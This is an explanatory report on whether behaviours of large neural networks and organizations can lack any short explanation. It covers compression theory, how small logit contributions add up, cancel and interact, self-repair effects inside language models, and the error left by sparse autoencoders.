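# Behaviors with No Short Explanation in Large Neural Networks and Large Organizations

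## What would it mean for a behavior to have no short explanation?

An outcome in a large neural network or a large organization may result from so many small contributions that any account short enough to read omits most of what produced it. This could be true when a language model gives one answer rather than another, or when a ministry approves a project that nobody on its staff remembers choosing. People usually assume that a patient investigator could find a brief, true account of such an outcome, but there may not be one.

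In this report, a *behavior* is a specified output or pattern of outputs of a network or an organization, such as one answer, one ability or one decision. A *short explanation* is an account that predicts the behavior, and how it would change, to a stated accuracy, while being far shorter than the full record of the process that produced it.

### Networks, organizations and their records

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. In a language model, the input numbers represent text, and the output numbers give a probability for each word fragment that might come next. Layers of small units, which researchers loosely call neurons, connect the input to the output, and numbers called *weights* set how strongly each unit influences the units after it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with billions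 or even trillions of random weights, and a separate algorithm adjusts them slightly after each of trillions of attempts to predict the next word. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, change with each new prompt.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for meaning in combinations of them. A *feature* is a direction in the activations (a weighted mixture of many neurons) that represents some property of the input or the coming output. Gyges retells the best-known example in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude that became active in discussions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at a high value, the model brought up the bridge whether or not that made sense.

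A network can store more features than it has neurons by representing them as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, which has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. The directions overlap slightly, so features interfere with one another, but the harm is limited because few features are active at any moment. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. It is the reason they use sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rebuild the activations from a few entries of a large dictionary.

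A *circuit* is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a particular computation, such as finding a relevant word earlier in a sentence. They test such beliefs by *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting one part of the network and observing how the output changes. An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the part was doing nothing. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function, and cases in which several separate clusters had already been doing the same thing.

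Since an organization has no weights to read, the evidence of how it behaved comes from records and testimony. Records are what its work produces at the time, such as emails, minutes, drafts, ledgers and access logs. Testimony is what its members say afterwards, in an interview or under oath, about what they did, knew and intended. The two can disagree, and something similar happens in language models. When a user asks a model how it added two numbers, its written answer is roughly equivalent to testimony. The model may write that it carried the digits, as schoolchildren do, but its activations, as Gyges summarizes the research, show numbers laid out on a circle or helix and added by rotation.

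A network's record is also far better than an organization's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that investigators of a network can observe every value exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. In a company, conversations in corridors go unrecorded, and no one can rerun a board's decision with one member missing.

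Even a perfect record of a behavior does not explain it. Suppose that a model with a hundred billion weights uses each of them once for every word fragment it produces. Reading through the multiplications for a single fragment, at one per second, would take a person more than three thousand years. Even then, the reader would have to run the whole computation again to find out what the model would have written if the question had been worded differently. A collection of every email a firm sent in a year has the same defect, and it is also an incomplete record of what the firm did.

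### Is the arithmetic already an explanation?

Some researchers reject the puzzle. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that people do know how networks work, because people designed and built them. They know a network's structure, its purpose, and the mathematical function it is trained to approximate. The paper calls it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to describe networks as black boxes, since an air of mystery helps to sell products. It adds that every computational system, from pendulums to databases, behaves in ways nobody can predict or control, and that "understanding" is not a technical term in these debates.

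In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from much the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion. They grant that anyone with the weights and the elementary operations has, in a sense, a complete description of the network. But they know of nobody who can explain how a trained network chooses one move over another in the board game Go, except by pointing to those weights. In an essay that predates the preprint by Guest and colleagues, Gyges likewise says that people understand the matrices, the training procedure and the training objective, but not what training has put into the matrices.

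The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the procedure and representations that achieve it, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks and conclude that researchers know essentially everything there is to know, formally, about the machinery. The items that Guest and colleagues list as known concern the machinery and the goal. Interpretability researchers say they lack knowledge of the procedure in between.

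The preprint's argument also depends on the pendulum and the database being more like a trained network than they are. A line or two of mathematics governs even a jointed pendulum, and prediction fails only because small errors in measuring its starting position grow. A database has no governing law and may be enormous, but any single answer from it can be explained by pointing to the row that holds it. A trained network has no such short law, and usually no such row. Guest and colleagues are right that nothing in a network happens outside the arithmetic, and a system without a short explanation need not be mysterious. But the mechanism they call known is the full set of weights and the operations on them, and the length of that description is the original difficulty. Their complaint about the word "understanding" is also fair, and a definition in terms of length partly addresses it.

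### Measuring the length of an account

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has long argued that comprehension is compression. *On the intelligibility of the universe* (Chaitin, 2002) proposes that a theory is like a computer program that calculates observations, and that the complexity of a thing is the size of the smallest program that calculates it. His *Epistemology as Information Theory* adds that a theory exactly the same length as the facts does not count. Any finite set of facts has such a theory, because a program can simply print them, so counting it would make everything comprehensible.

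The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A behavior can be treated as a string by writing down its outputs in a fixed order. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the sequence will print it. The third is irregular but contains about four times as many 0s as 1s, and a program can use that imbalance to save some of the length, though not most of it.

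The choice of programming language has a limited effect, because the shortest programs for the same string in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the string. Grünwald describes two practical problems with the definition. No program can find the shortest program for every string, and for small amounts of data the constant may be larger than everything else.

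Statisticians therefore use a weaker version, the two-part code. One part is the length of the account, and the other is the length of the corrections that somebody would need in order to recover the data from it. If H is a hypothesis and D the data, the total is

L(H) + L(D | H),

and the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. When H assigns probabilities, the length of the corrections is −log₂ P(D | H) bits, so that a good prediction costs little and a confident mistake costs a lot.

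Suppose that a model gives 10,000 yes-or-no answers, half of them yes, in no evident order. Listing them takes 10,000 bits. If a rule predicts nine in ten of the answers, correcting the rest takes about 4,700 bits, because the corrections must specify which predictions are wrong. The rule saves about 5,300 bits, minus its own length. At eight bits per character, it shortens the description if it fits into about 660 characters, roughly a paragraph. A twenty-page rule would make the description longer than the bare list, at least for these 10,000 answers. The 4,700 bits of corrections are the *unexplained remainder*, the part of the behavior that the rule does not reproduce.

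Whether a real network's weights count as a short hypothesis about its training data depends on the code used to measure length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a two-part code for a network must round the weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) likewise finds considerable freedom in how to specify such a code for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The length of an explanation is therefore meaningful only when reported with the code used to measure it.

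Being short is also not enough to make a description an explanation. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, it is not obvious that anybody understands the document better for having the zip file. A reader cannot tell from the compressed file what would happen if something changed, so the definition of a short explanation requires that it let a reader work this out, in addition to making predictions.

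### Why nobody can prove that a short account is missing

We can show by counting that most long strings have no short description. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can be shortened by more than c bits. For example, fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by more than twenty bits.

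The count establishes that strings without short descriptions are common, so nobody can assume in advance that a behavior has one. It does not show that most behaviors have no short explanation, because it covers all possible strings, and networks do not draw their outputs from that collection at random. A network that performs well on inputs absent from its training data has picked up some regularity, and regularity makes compression possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi even define structure as compressibility.

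A formal system of mathematics that proves only true statements cannot prove that a particular string has no program shorter than itself if the string is much longer than the system's axioms and rules. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the argument. Suppose the axioms and rules fit into f bits, and the system could prove that no program shorter than n bits prints some particular n-bit string, where n is much larger than f. Then one could write a program that works through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first proof of such a result for an n-bit string, and prints that string. This program needs only the f bits of the system, a few more to state n, and some fixed instructions, so it is much shorter than n bits. It would therefore print a string that no program shorter than n bits can print, which is a contradiction.

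Every sound system of mathematics therefore has a limit, set roughly by the length of its own description, and cannot prove that any string longer than this limit is incompressible, even though nearly all such strings are close to incompressible. The axioms of ordinary mathematics fit on a few pages, whereas the recorded behavior of a large network runs to billions of bits, so the cases of interest are far above the limit.

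In practice, then, "this has no short explanation" nearly always means that nobody has found one. The theorem concerns programs of every kind, but one can often prove that no short explanation exists within a narrower class. For example, one might prove that no polynomial below a certain degree passes through a set of points, or that no decision tree with fewer than fifty branches reproduces a set of rulings. Grünwald recommends restricted description methods because their shortest descriptions are computable, but these methods miss some real regularities.

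Evidence can support the claim that a behavior has no short explanation, even when it falls short of proof. Someone who produces a sequence by tossing a coin has excellent grounds for believing that it has no pattern, and a long failed search by able people is some evidence that no short explanation exists. If someone does find one, that settles the question at once, because anyone can test it against the behavior.

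### Four choices behind any verdict

Even the claim that nobody has found a short explanation for a behavior is meaningless until someone specifies the behavior, how accurate the explanation must be, which terms its audience already knows, and whether it must cover one output or all of them.

The first step is to specify the behavior, because one system can have some behaviors with short explanations and others without. A network that plays both noughts and crosses and Go has at least two abilities, and a short explanation of one does not explain the other. In a company, there may be a one-line explanation for why invoices went out late in March (the billing clerk was ill) but none for the choice of suppliers over ten years. Claims that a system "cannot be explained" usually don't specify which behavior they mean.

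The required accuracy changes the answer just as much. The rule that predicted nine answers in ten gets 1,000 of the 10,000 wrong, so it needs a list of 500 exceptions to reach 95 percent and 900 to reach 99. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob put forward in 2025, that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that one must also choose the metric that defines precision. An explanation accurate enough for monitoring a model may be useless for guaranteeing that it never does a certain thing.

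The length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary its reader already knows. If a doctor writes "sepsis" in a patient's notes, a colleague learns from one word what a layman would need a chapter to follow. The chapter is like the constant in the mathematical result about programming languages, where the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount. Spread over a thousand cases, the chapter adds little to each. For a single decision, it may be many times longer than the rest of the explanation, which is then short for an insider and long for everyone else.

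An explanation of a single output has to cover similar inputs as well. An applicant refused a loan wants to know whether a higher income, a different postcode or another official would have led the bank to approve it. Recording the refusal takes only one bit, but that record doesn't explain the decision, so description length alone is a poor test of whether a single output has a short explanation. An explanation that covers similar inputs may still be much shorter than an account of the whole system, because most of the system may be irrelevant to those inputs. For the same reason, a clear explanation of one output gives little ground for confidence about the next.

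### The game of Go

The rule by which a network learns a skill can be much shorter than a description of the skill itself. Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on this difference. The code that trains a network to play Go well fills a few screens, and students come to understand it, but the resulting skill is stored in millions of weights.

They compare Go with tic-tac-toe. Although 255,168 different games of tic-tac-toe are possible, a player who follows three rules in order of priority can't be beaten. Go has no known equivalent, despite centuries of instructional books. They suggest that its rules of good play are heavy-tailed, meaning that however many of the most useful ones a player has learned, the rest still carry a lot of information about how to play better.

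Lillicrap and Kording explain this by arguing that most of the information in a capable network comes from the world, and that much of the world consists of arbitrary particulars. Their example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, but no general principle generates these facts. Lillicrap and Kording add that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that even the compressed networks were not readable in any useful sense. They also do not expect to summarize a brain the way temperature and pressure summarize a gas, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. They advise neuroscientists to study how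 brains learn and to leave the learned connections alone for now.

The balloon example does not fit Go very well. The rules of Go take up about a page, and AlphaZero, a successor to the AlphaGo program that Lillicrap and Kording discuss, learned to play from those rules alone by playing against itself. A computer with exactly repeatable arithmetic would produce the same weights again if given the training code, the rules and the starting value of the random number generator. The skill is therefore quite simple by Kolmogorov's definition, because a short program can output the weights.

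Go may lack a short account that anybody can *use*. The small program predicts the next move only after it has repeated the entire training and rebuilt the long list of weights. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a measure of explanation has to combine the length of an account with a limit on the work needed to get a prediction from it. A language model lacks even the small program, since that program would have to contain the training text, so the argument from balloons is strong in that case.

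It is hard to say how strong the case is that some behaviors have no short explanation. Lillicrap and Kording write that there is "no known compact way" to value a position in Go, which means only that nobody has found one yet, and they allow that an intermediate language might one day make such networks describable. Their evidence supports the view that short accounts of rich skills are difficult to find, but it cannot rule them out.

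### Three cases to keep apart

An investigator may fail to find a short explanation because none exists at the chosen accuracy. Gyges predicts that as systems become more advanced, it will be harder, and in some cases impossible, to know why they do what they do. If a system were as optimized as possible, with nothing wasted, the only correct explanation of anything it did would be the entire system. Present networks are not that optimized. For example, the duplicate clusters that Quanta Magazine describes are waste that such a system would lack. Even a system without waste could have a short approximate explanation, if its owner tolerated errors.

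Another possibility is that a short explanation exists but nobody has found it. This should be the default interpretation of any failed search. It reflects the searchers and their tools as well as the system, and it goes out of date, so a claim that nobody can explain a certain ability needs to include the year.

The last possibility is that a short explanation exists but uses concepts people do not have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those a human interpreter understands. Some of the machine's concepts may be unfamiliar but learnable with effort and good teaching. Others, which they call alien concepts, could not be translated into human ones at all. If a much smaller network predicted a behavior accurately but no person could understand that network either, that would suggest the behavior belongs in this category. The compressed image classifiers that Lillicrap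 and Kording mention come close, although 100,000 parameters is not short, and people may not have studied these classifiers for long enough.

Interpretability research depends on alien concepts being few or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behavior of the systems being studied. Its strong form holds that they can understand all of it, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both forms as conjectures and do not argue for either.

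## When do many small contributions add up to something no summary captures?

An investigator with all the right concepts can still fail to summarize an outcome when it is the total of thousands of small amounts and no handful of them makes up most of it. Many totals with thousands of terms are easy to summarize, however. Whether a total is easy to summarize depends on how its terms are related, as a few simple sums can show.

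In a language model the total is literal. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each word fragment it reads, and every component adds its output to that list. A final multiplication turns the list into a score, or *logit*, for each possible next fragment, and the highest logit belongs to the most probable one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the logit of a fragment t as, in essence,

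logit(t) = (1/σ) · Σⱼ (aⱼ + mⱼ) · uₜ.

Here aⱼ is the output of the attention block in layer j, which brings in information from earlier fragments, and mⱼ is the output of the layer's MLP, a block of neurons that works on one fragment at a time. The direction uₜ represents t, and σ is a scaling factor. If σ is held fixed, each layer's contribution to the score is a single number, and these numbers can be added together. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) breaks the sum down into the contributions of the 46,080 individual neurons and attention channels in a small model built like OpenAI's GPT-2. Few decisions in an organization are exact sums like this, though a vote or a budget is.

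### How quickly the contributions shrink

Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 positive contributions, and the i-th largest has size 1/iᵃ. A larger exponent a means the sizes fall faster. How many of the largest contributions does it take to reach 90 percent of the total?

When a = 2, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.645, and the target, 90 percent of the total, is 1.480. The first five terms add up to 1.464 and the sixth brings the sum to 1.491, so six are enough. When a = 1, the first n terms add up to roughly ln n + 0.577. The total is 9.788 and the target is 8.809, so ln n has to reach 8.232, which takes about 3,760 terms. When a = 0.5, the first n terms add up to roughly 2√n − 1.46. The total is 198.5 and the target is 178.7, so √n has to reach about 90, which takes about 8,100 terms.

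| Exponent a | Share of the total in the ten largest | Contributions needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 6 |
| 1 | 30% | about 3,760 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | about 8,100 |

With a = 2, a list of six is a good summary, even for a million contributions. With a = 0.5, the ten largest account for very little of the total. The case a = 1 is the most likely to mislead, because a researcher who studies the ten largest contributions will find that they matter and may not notice that 70 percent of the total lies elsewhere. The list needed in this case also grows with the number of contributions, reaching about 237,000 for a million.

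Just identifying the contributions also adds length to the account. Picking out six components from 10,000 takes about 70 bits, or nine characters of text, while picking out 3,760 takes about 9,500 bits. Explaining what each component does takes more. The formula 1/i describes all the sizes in one line, but it doesn't specify which component has which size, or how the ranking would change with a different input.

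### Contributions that cancel

Contributions to a logit can be negative. Suppose 5,050 contributions of +0.01 favor one answer and 4,950 of −0.01 favor another. The margin is 50.50 − 49.50 = +1.00, so the model gives the first answer. Removing one positive contribution lowers the margin to 0.99. Removing 100 produces a tie, and removing 101 reverses the sign.

Removing any 101 of the positive contributions changes the answer, and the number of ways to choose them has 214 digits. An investigator who removes one such set and sees the answer change has found a real effect, but has no grounds for calling that set *the* cause. The number needed also depends on the method. If the investigator overwrites positive contributions with −0.01 instead of deleting them, 51 are enough.

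A short rule still predicts the result of every deletion experiment: the answer survives as long as the deleted positives outnumber the deleted negatives by fewer than 100. But a user would ask what the model would have answered if the prompt had been worded differently, and the rule doesn't help with that. If each of the 10,000 signs depends on the wording in its own way, answering the user's question means working out all of them again.

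Cancellation also makes it unclear what 90 percent refers to. In this example, 90 positive contributions add up to 90 percent of the margin, but reaching 90 percent of the positive total takes 4,545, and reaching 90 percent of the total with signs ignored takes 9,000. Oskin found the same ambiguity in real predictions, where the median count was 53, 11,974 or 23,971 components depending on the denominator. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted fragment were typically seven times as large as the net amount in its favor.

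Oskin argues for the smallest count. That count is weak evidence on its own, because the 90 contributions in the example are an arbitrary selection from 5,050 identical ones. Better evidence is that removing the top-ranked components changed the model's predictions, while removing the same number at random did so at most 5 percent of the time. At least in that model, real contributions are very unequal, unlike those in the example.

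They still do not identify a single cause. Oskin searched from two starting points for small sets of components that could produce the predicted fragment with every other component at that position set to zero. When both searches succeeded, about half the pairs of sets shared at least half their members, but a fifth shared none. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

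*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in how researchers extract a circuit and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. This is evidence against treating them as equally good descriptions of the same thing. When two teams report different circuits, the model may contain redundant circuits, or the teams' methods may have produced the difference.

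### Many contributions with one cause

Now suppose that one upstream quantity q drives all 10,000 contributions, so that contribution i equals wᵢq. The total is q times the sum of the weights wᵢ, which is fixed. If the weights are similar, removing any one contribution changes the total by only about a ten-thousandth, and a full list still has 10,000 entries. But "q was high" explains the output and predicts how it would change with q. When ten thousand households turn up their heating on a cold evening, the grid operator can predict the demand from the temperature without tracking each household.

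The cause does not have to dominate any single contribution. Suppose that each of N contributions has standard deviation s, and that a shared influence accounts for a fraction ρ of each one's variance, with the rest independent. The variance of the total is then

N²s²ρ + Ns²(1 − ρ).

With N = 10,000, s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.01, the shared part is 100 and the independent part is 0.99. An influence that explains 1 percent of the variation in each contribution therefore explains 99 percent of the variation in the total. Someone who inspected the contributions one by one would probably miss this influence, so a long list of small contributions is weak evidence that no short explanation exists. Investigators have to vary the input and see which contributions change together.

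Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a common cause of this kind in language models. They asked four models to judge factual statements true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set those neurons to a series of values between the one for the actual statement (λ = +1) and the one for a matching statement with the opposite truth value (λ = −1). Across the four models they tracked 81 directions further downstream, and 68 of them fitted a straight line,

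contribution = own + γλ,

with a slope γ reliably different from zero. Each line has its own constants, but λ is the same for every direction in a model.

This kind of account doesn't explain q itself. If q is the sum of thousands of independent influences, explaining q raises the same difficulty.

### Explaining how often, but not why this time

When contributions are independent, a short explanation is enough to predict how often each total occurs. Suppose that each of the 10,000 contributions of size 0.01 is positive or negative with equal probability, like a coin toss, independently of the others. The average total is zero and the standard deviation is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Totals follow a bell curve. About 16 percent exceed +1, so a total of that size is quite ordinary, and about 2 percent exceed +2.

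The same sentence does not explain why a particular total was +1 rather than −1. Listing the 10,000 signs takes 10,000 bits, and knowing that the total was +1 reduces this only to about 9,992, so the total reveals almost nothing about the individual signs. Similarly, insurers can predict how many houses in a city will burn down next year but not which ones.

Whether a distribution is good enough depends on who is asking. It can satisfy a regulator who wants to know how often a bank wrongly refuses loans, but not an applicant who was refused. Physicists also accept an aggregate description when they describe a gas by its pressure.

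A network is deterministic, so "random" here can only describe how the contributions vary from one input to another, and their independence needs to be checked. The shared influence of 1 percent would raise the standard deviation of the total from 1 to about 10. The margin would then exceed +3 on 38 percent of inputs, compared with about 0.1 percent under the coin-toss account.

### Parts that depend on one another

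In all these sums, removing two contributions costs exactly as much as removing each separately and adding the losses. Networks contain parts for which this is false. If L is the loss from a removal, the general rule for two parts A and B is

L(A and B) = L(A) + L(B) + I(A, B),

where I is their interaction. Suppose that either part alone is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing A costs nothing, removing B costs nothing, and removing both costs 1, so the interaction is +1. A researcher who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the output needs both parts, removing either costs 1 and so does removing both, which makes the interaction −1. One-at-a-time tests then credit the two parts with twice the output that exists.

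In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues call these arrangements OR and AND gates, and add a third, the ADDER, for parts whose effects simply add. They found all three in GPT-2. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output needs only one input from each OR gate, and it can be any of them. A behavior that relied on twenty OR gates with two inputs each would therefore have more than a million equally small circuits. This helps explain why automatic searches return different circuits when researchers rerun them. Chen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by combining a test that disables connections in a normal run with one that restores them in a run on altered text. The inputs to an OR gate almost always did the same job, which suggests that a short description ("any of these will do") could replace a list of them.

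Other interactions are harder to condense. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had identified the circuit for this task as 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that make up its attention blocks. Ablating those 26 reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 reduced it by only 3.68.

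The difference comes from the other 118 heads. Ablating them reduced the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but increased it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone. Whether those heads help the model therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a search through combinations of parts is guaranteed to account for such effects, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

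*Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) shows how much this can matter for ordinary attributions, through a controlled comparison of model versions with and without nonlinear parts. In the purely linear versions, the contribution attributed to an element matched, to numerical precision, the effect of removing it. With an MLP added, the attributed size of the median contribution was wrong by 43 to 48 percent. The ranking was more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.8, so attributions in that model still identified roughly which elements mattered most.

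### Self-repair in language models

The best-known evidence that large models behave this way comes from McGrath and colleagues. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, to a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each prompt, they calculated how much each layer added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, let the later layers run, and measured how far the logit fell.

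For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation may also disrupt later layers. McGrath and colleagues traced the shortfall to two changes downstream. A later attention layer contributed more than it had in the intact model, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so ablation would measure a contribution of 1.0 as about 0.3.

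Some researchers had attributed such backups to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model has them even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for them to form. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the layer that produces an answer in the intact model is responsible for it, or the parts that can produce it when that layer is missing. They leave the question open.

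The effect was also large in later measurements. When Oskin removed the top-ranked components for a prediction, the logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that the usual test, which ranks heads by the damage from removing each one alone, easily misses backups. The test barely separated eight GPT-2 heads that earlier work had identified as backups from the rest, scoring 0.60 where guessing gives 0.50. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94, but this method requires researchers to know the main heads first.

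Layers can oppose each other even in undamaged models, although the word "repair" suggests that a model detects damage and responds to it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer just before it had written, on nearly every word fragment. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models.

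A part that always cancels some of another part's output can look exactly like one that repairs damage. Suppose one part adds x to a logit and a later part always subtracts 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. When a researcher deletes the first part, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, as if something had restored 70 percent of the loss.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is what researchers have been seeing. Of the 68 downstream directions that followed their straight-line rule, 52 had negative slopes, so they pushed against the main neurons' signal and eased off as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues summarize *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) as concluding that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Their own lines, fitted at three settings of the main neurons, predicted the contributions at two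 intermediate settings with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. If the rule held widely, much of the apparent irregularity would have a short explanation. So far they have tested it mainly on true/false verdicts, read at a single word, and on directions they selected because the directions' outputs were related to truth or falsity.

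## What do sparse dictionaries leave unexplained in a language model?

The experiments on self-repair measured contributions from layers, attention heads and neurons, the parts that engineers built into the network. An explanation that uses features could be much shorter, because a single feature may be spread across thousands of neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find these features. If an SAE rebuilt a model's activations perfectly from a few readable features at a time, every internal state would have a short description. Current SAEs leave a sizable error, and knowing what it consists of would help determine whether some outputs lack a short explanation.

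### How researchers train a dictionary

Researchers first run ordinary text through the language model and record its activations at one layer, a list of numbers x for each word fragment. The SAE's *encoder* gives every entry in the dictionary a score for how strongly it appears in x. A *sparsity rule* sets most of the scores to zero. The *decoder* multiplies the direction of each remaining entry by its score and adds up the results to get x̂, the rebuilt activations.

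Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k highest scores. In symbols,

z = TopK(E(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b,

where E holds the encoder's weights, D holds the dictionary's directions, b is an offset, and z is the list of scores. The training algorithm adjusts E, D and b to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the true and the rebuilt activations. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Researchers label the entries afterwards, by reading passages in which each one is active.

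Suppose x is (2.9, 0.2, 4.1), b is zero and k is 1. One entry has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and its score is its overlap with x, 0.6 × 2.9 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.02. If every other entry scores lower, the SAE rebuilds x as 5.02 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), or about (3.01, 0, 4.02). One score has replaced three numbers. The squared error is about 0.06, while the squared length of x is 25.26.

Many SAEs have no fixed k. Some older ones add to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores. Gao and colleagues criticize this penalty because it pulls every score toward zero. Other SAEs give each entry a threshold and penalize the number of entries whose scores exceed it.

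Any sparsity rule limits what the SAE can show. With k set to 100, the SAE describes every activation with 100 entries. If a model used 5,000 weak features on one input, the SAE would still return 100 entries, and whatever those entries didn't capture would end up in the error. Evidence that an internal state needs a long description can therefore appear only in the error.

### Two ways to measure the error

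The simpler measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation.

An SAE could do well on this measure and still miss something that affects the model's predictions, so researchers also replace x with x̂, run the later layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next fragment. They often compare this increase in loss with the increase from setting the whole layer to zero. Suppose the prediction loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 12.0 with the layer set to zero, and 2.18 with the rebuilt activations. The SAE has then avoided 98.2 percent of the increase caused by zeroing the layer.

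Gao and colleagues got that score, 98.2 percent, with their largest SAE for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but they warned against relying on it. The score compares the SAE with zeroing the layer, which damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE looks good. They preferred to measure how much computing power it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 using the rebuilt activations. With activations replaced at only one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power.

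### A floor under the error

That SAE had 16 million entries, and Gao and colleagues trained many smaller ones to see how the error changed with size. It fell along a smooth curve called a power law, but the curve fitted the data substantially better when they added a constant that growth does not reduce. With their published coefficients and k set to 128, the fraction of variance that a dictionary of n entries leaves unexplained is roughly

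2.14 / n^0.22 + 0.18.

For 16 million entries, the formula gives about 23 percent unexplained. A dictionary a hundred times larger would still leave about 20 percent, if the trend held that far, and no dictionary would get below 18 percent. This lower limit changes only slowly with k and is about 20 percent at k = 32.

Gao and colleagues did not at first see why the error should include a constant term. They suggest that activations may contain another kind of structure, with pure noise as the extreme case. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly with dictionary size in larger models.

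The constant describes the SAEs they trained and is not a law about GPT-4. They point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have an entry for every possible activation, and so reconstruct each one exactly with a single active entry. It would explain nothing, because its dictionary would be at least as long as the data.

### Splitting the error in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated what the error consists of. They use the astronomers' term *dark matter* for everything in the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild. They studied 329 SAEs that other teams had released for three open models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. From 300 passages of 1,024 fragments each, they dropped the early positions, which SAEs rebuild more accurately, and kept about 247,000 activations.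 They fitted their predictions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

They used linear regression, which multiplies the numbers in x by fixed weights and adds up the results. They first predicted the size of the error. The regression accounted for 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared size, depending on the model, layer and SAE. In their abstract, they give the figure as over 90 percent.

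A predictable error size suggests that the error contains features missing from the dictionary. Suppose that an SAE lacks three perpendicular features whose strengths are always 2, 3 and 5 when active. If the features with strengths 2 and 3 are active, the squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. A regression that gives the three directions the weights 2, 3 and 5 also returns 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13, and is also correct for every other combination. The prediction is less exact when the strengths vary. If the error were unstructured noise, the regression could predict very little of its size.

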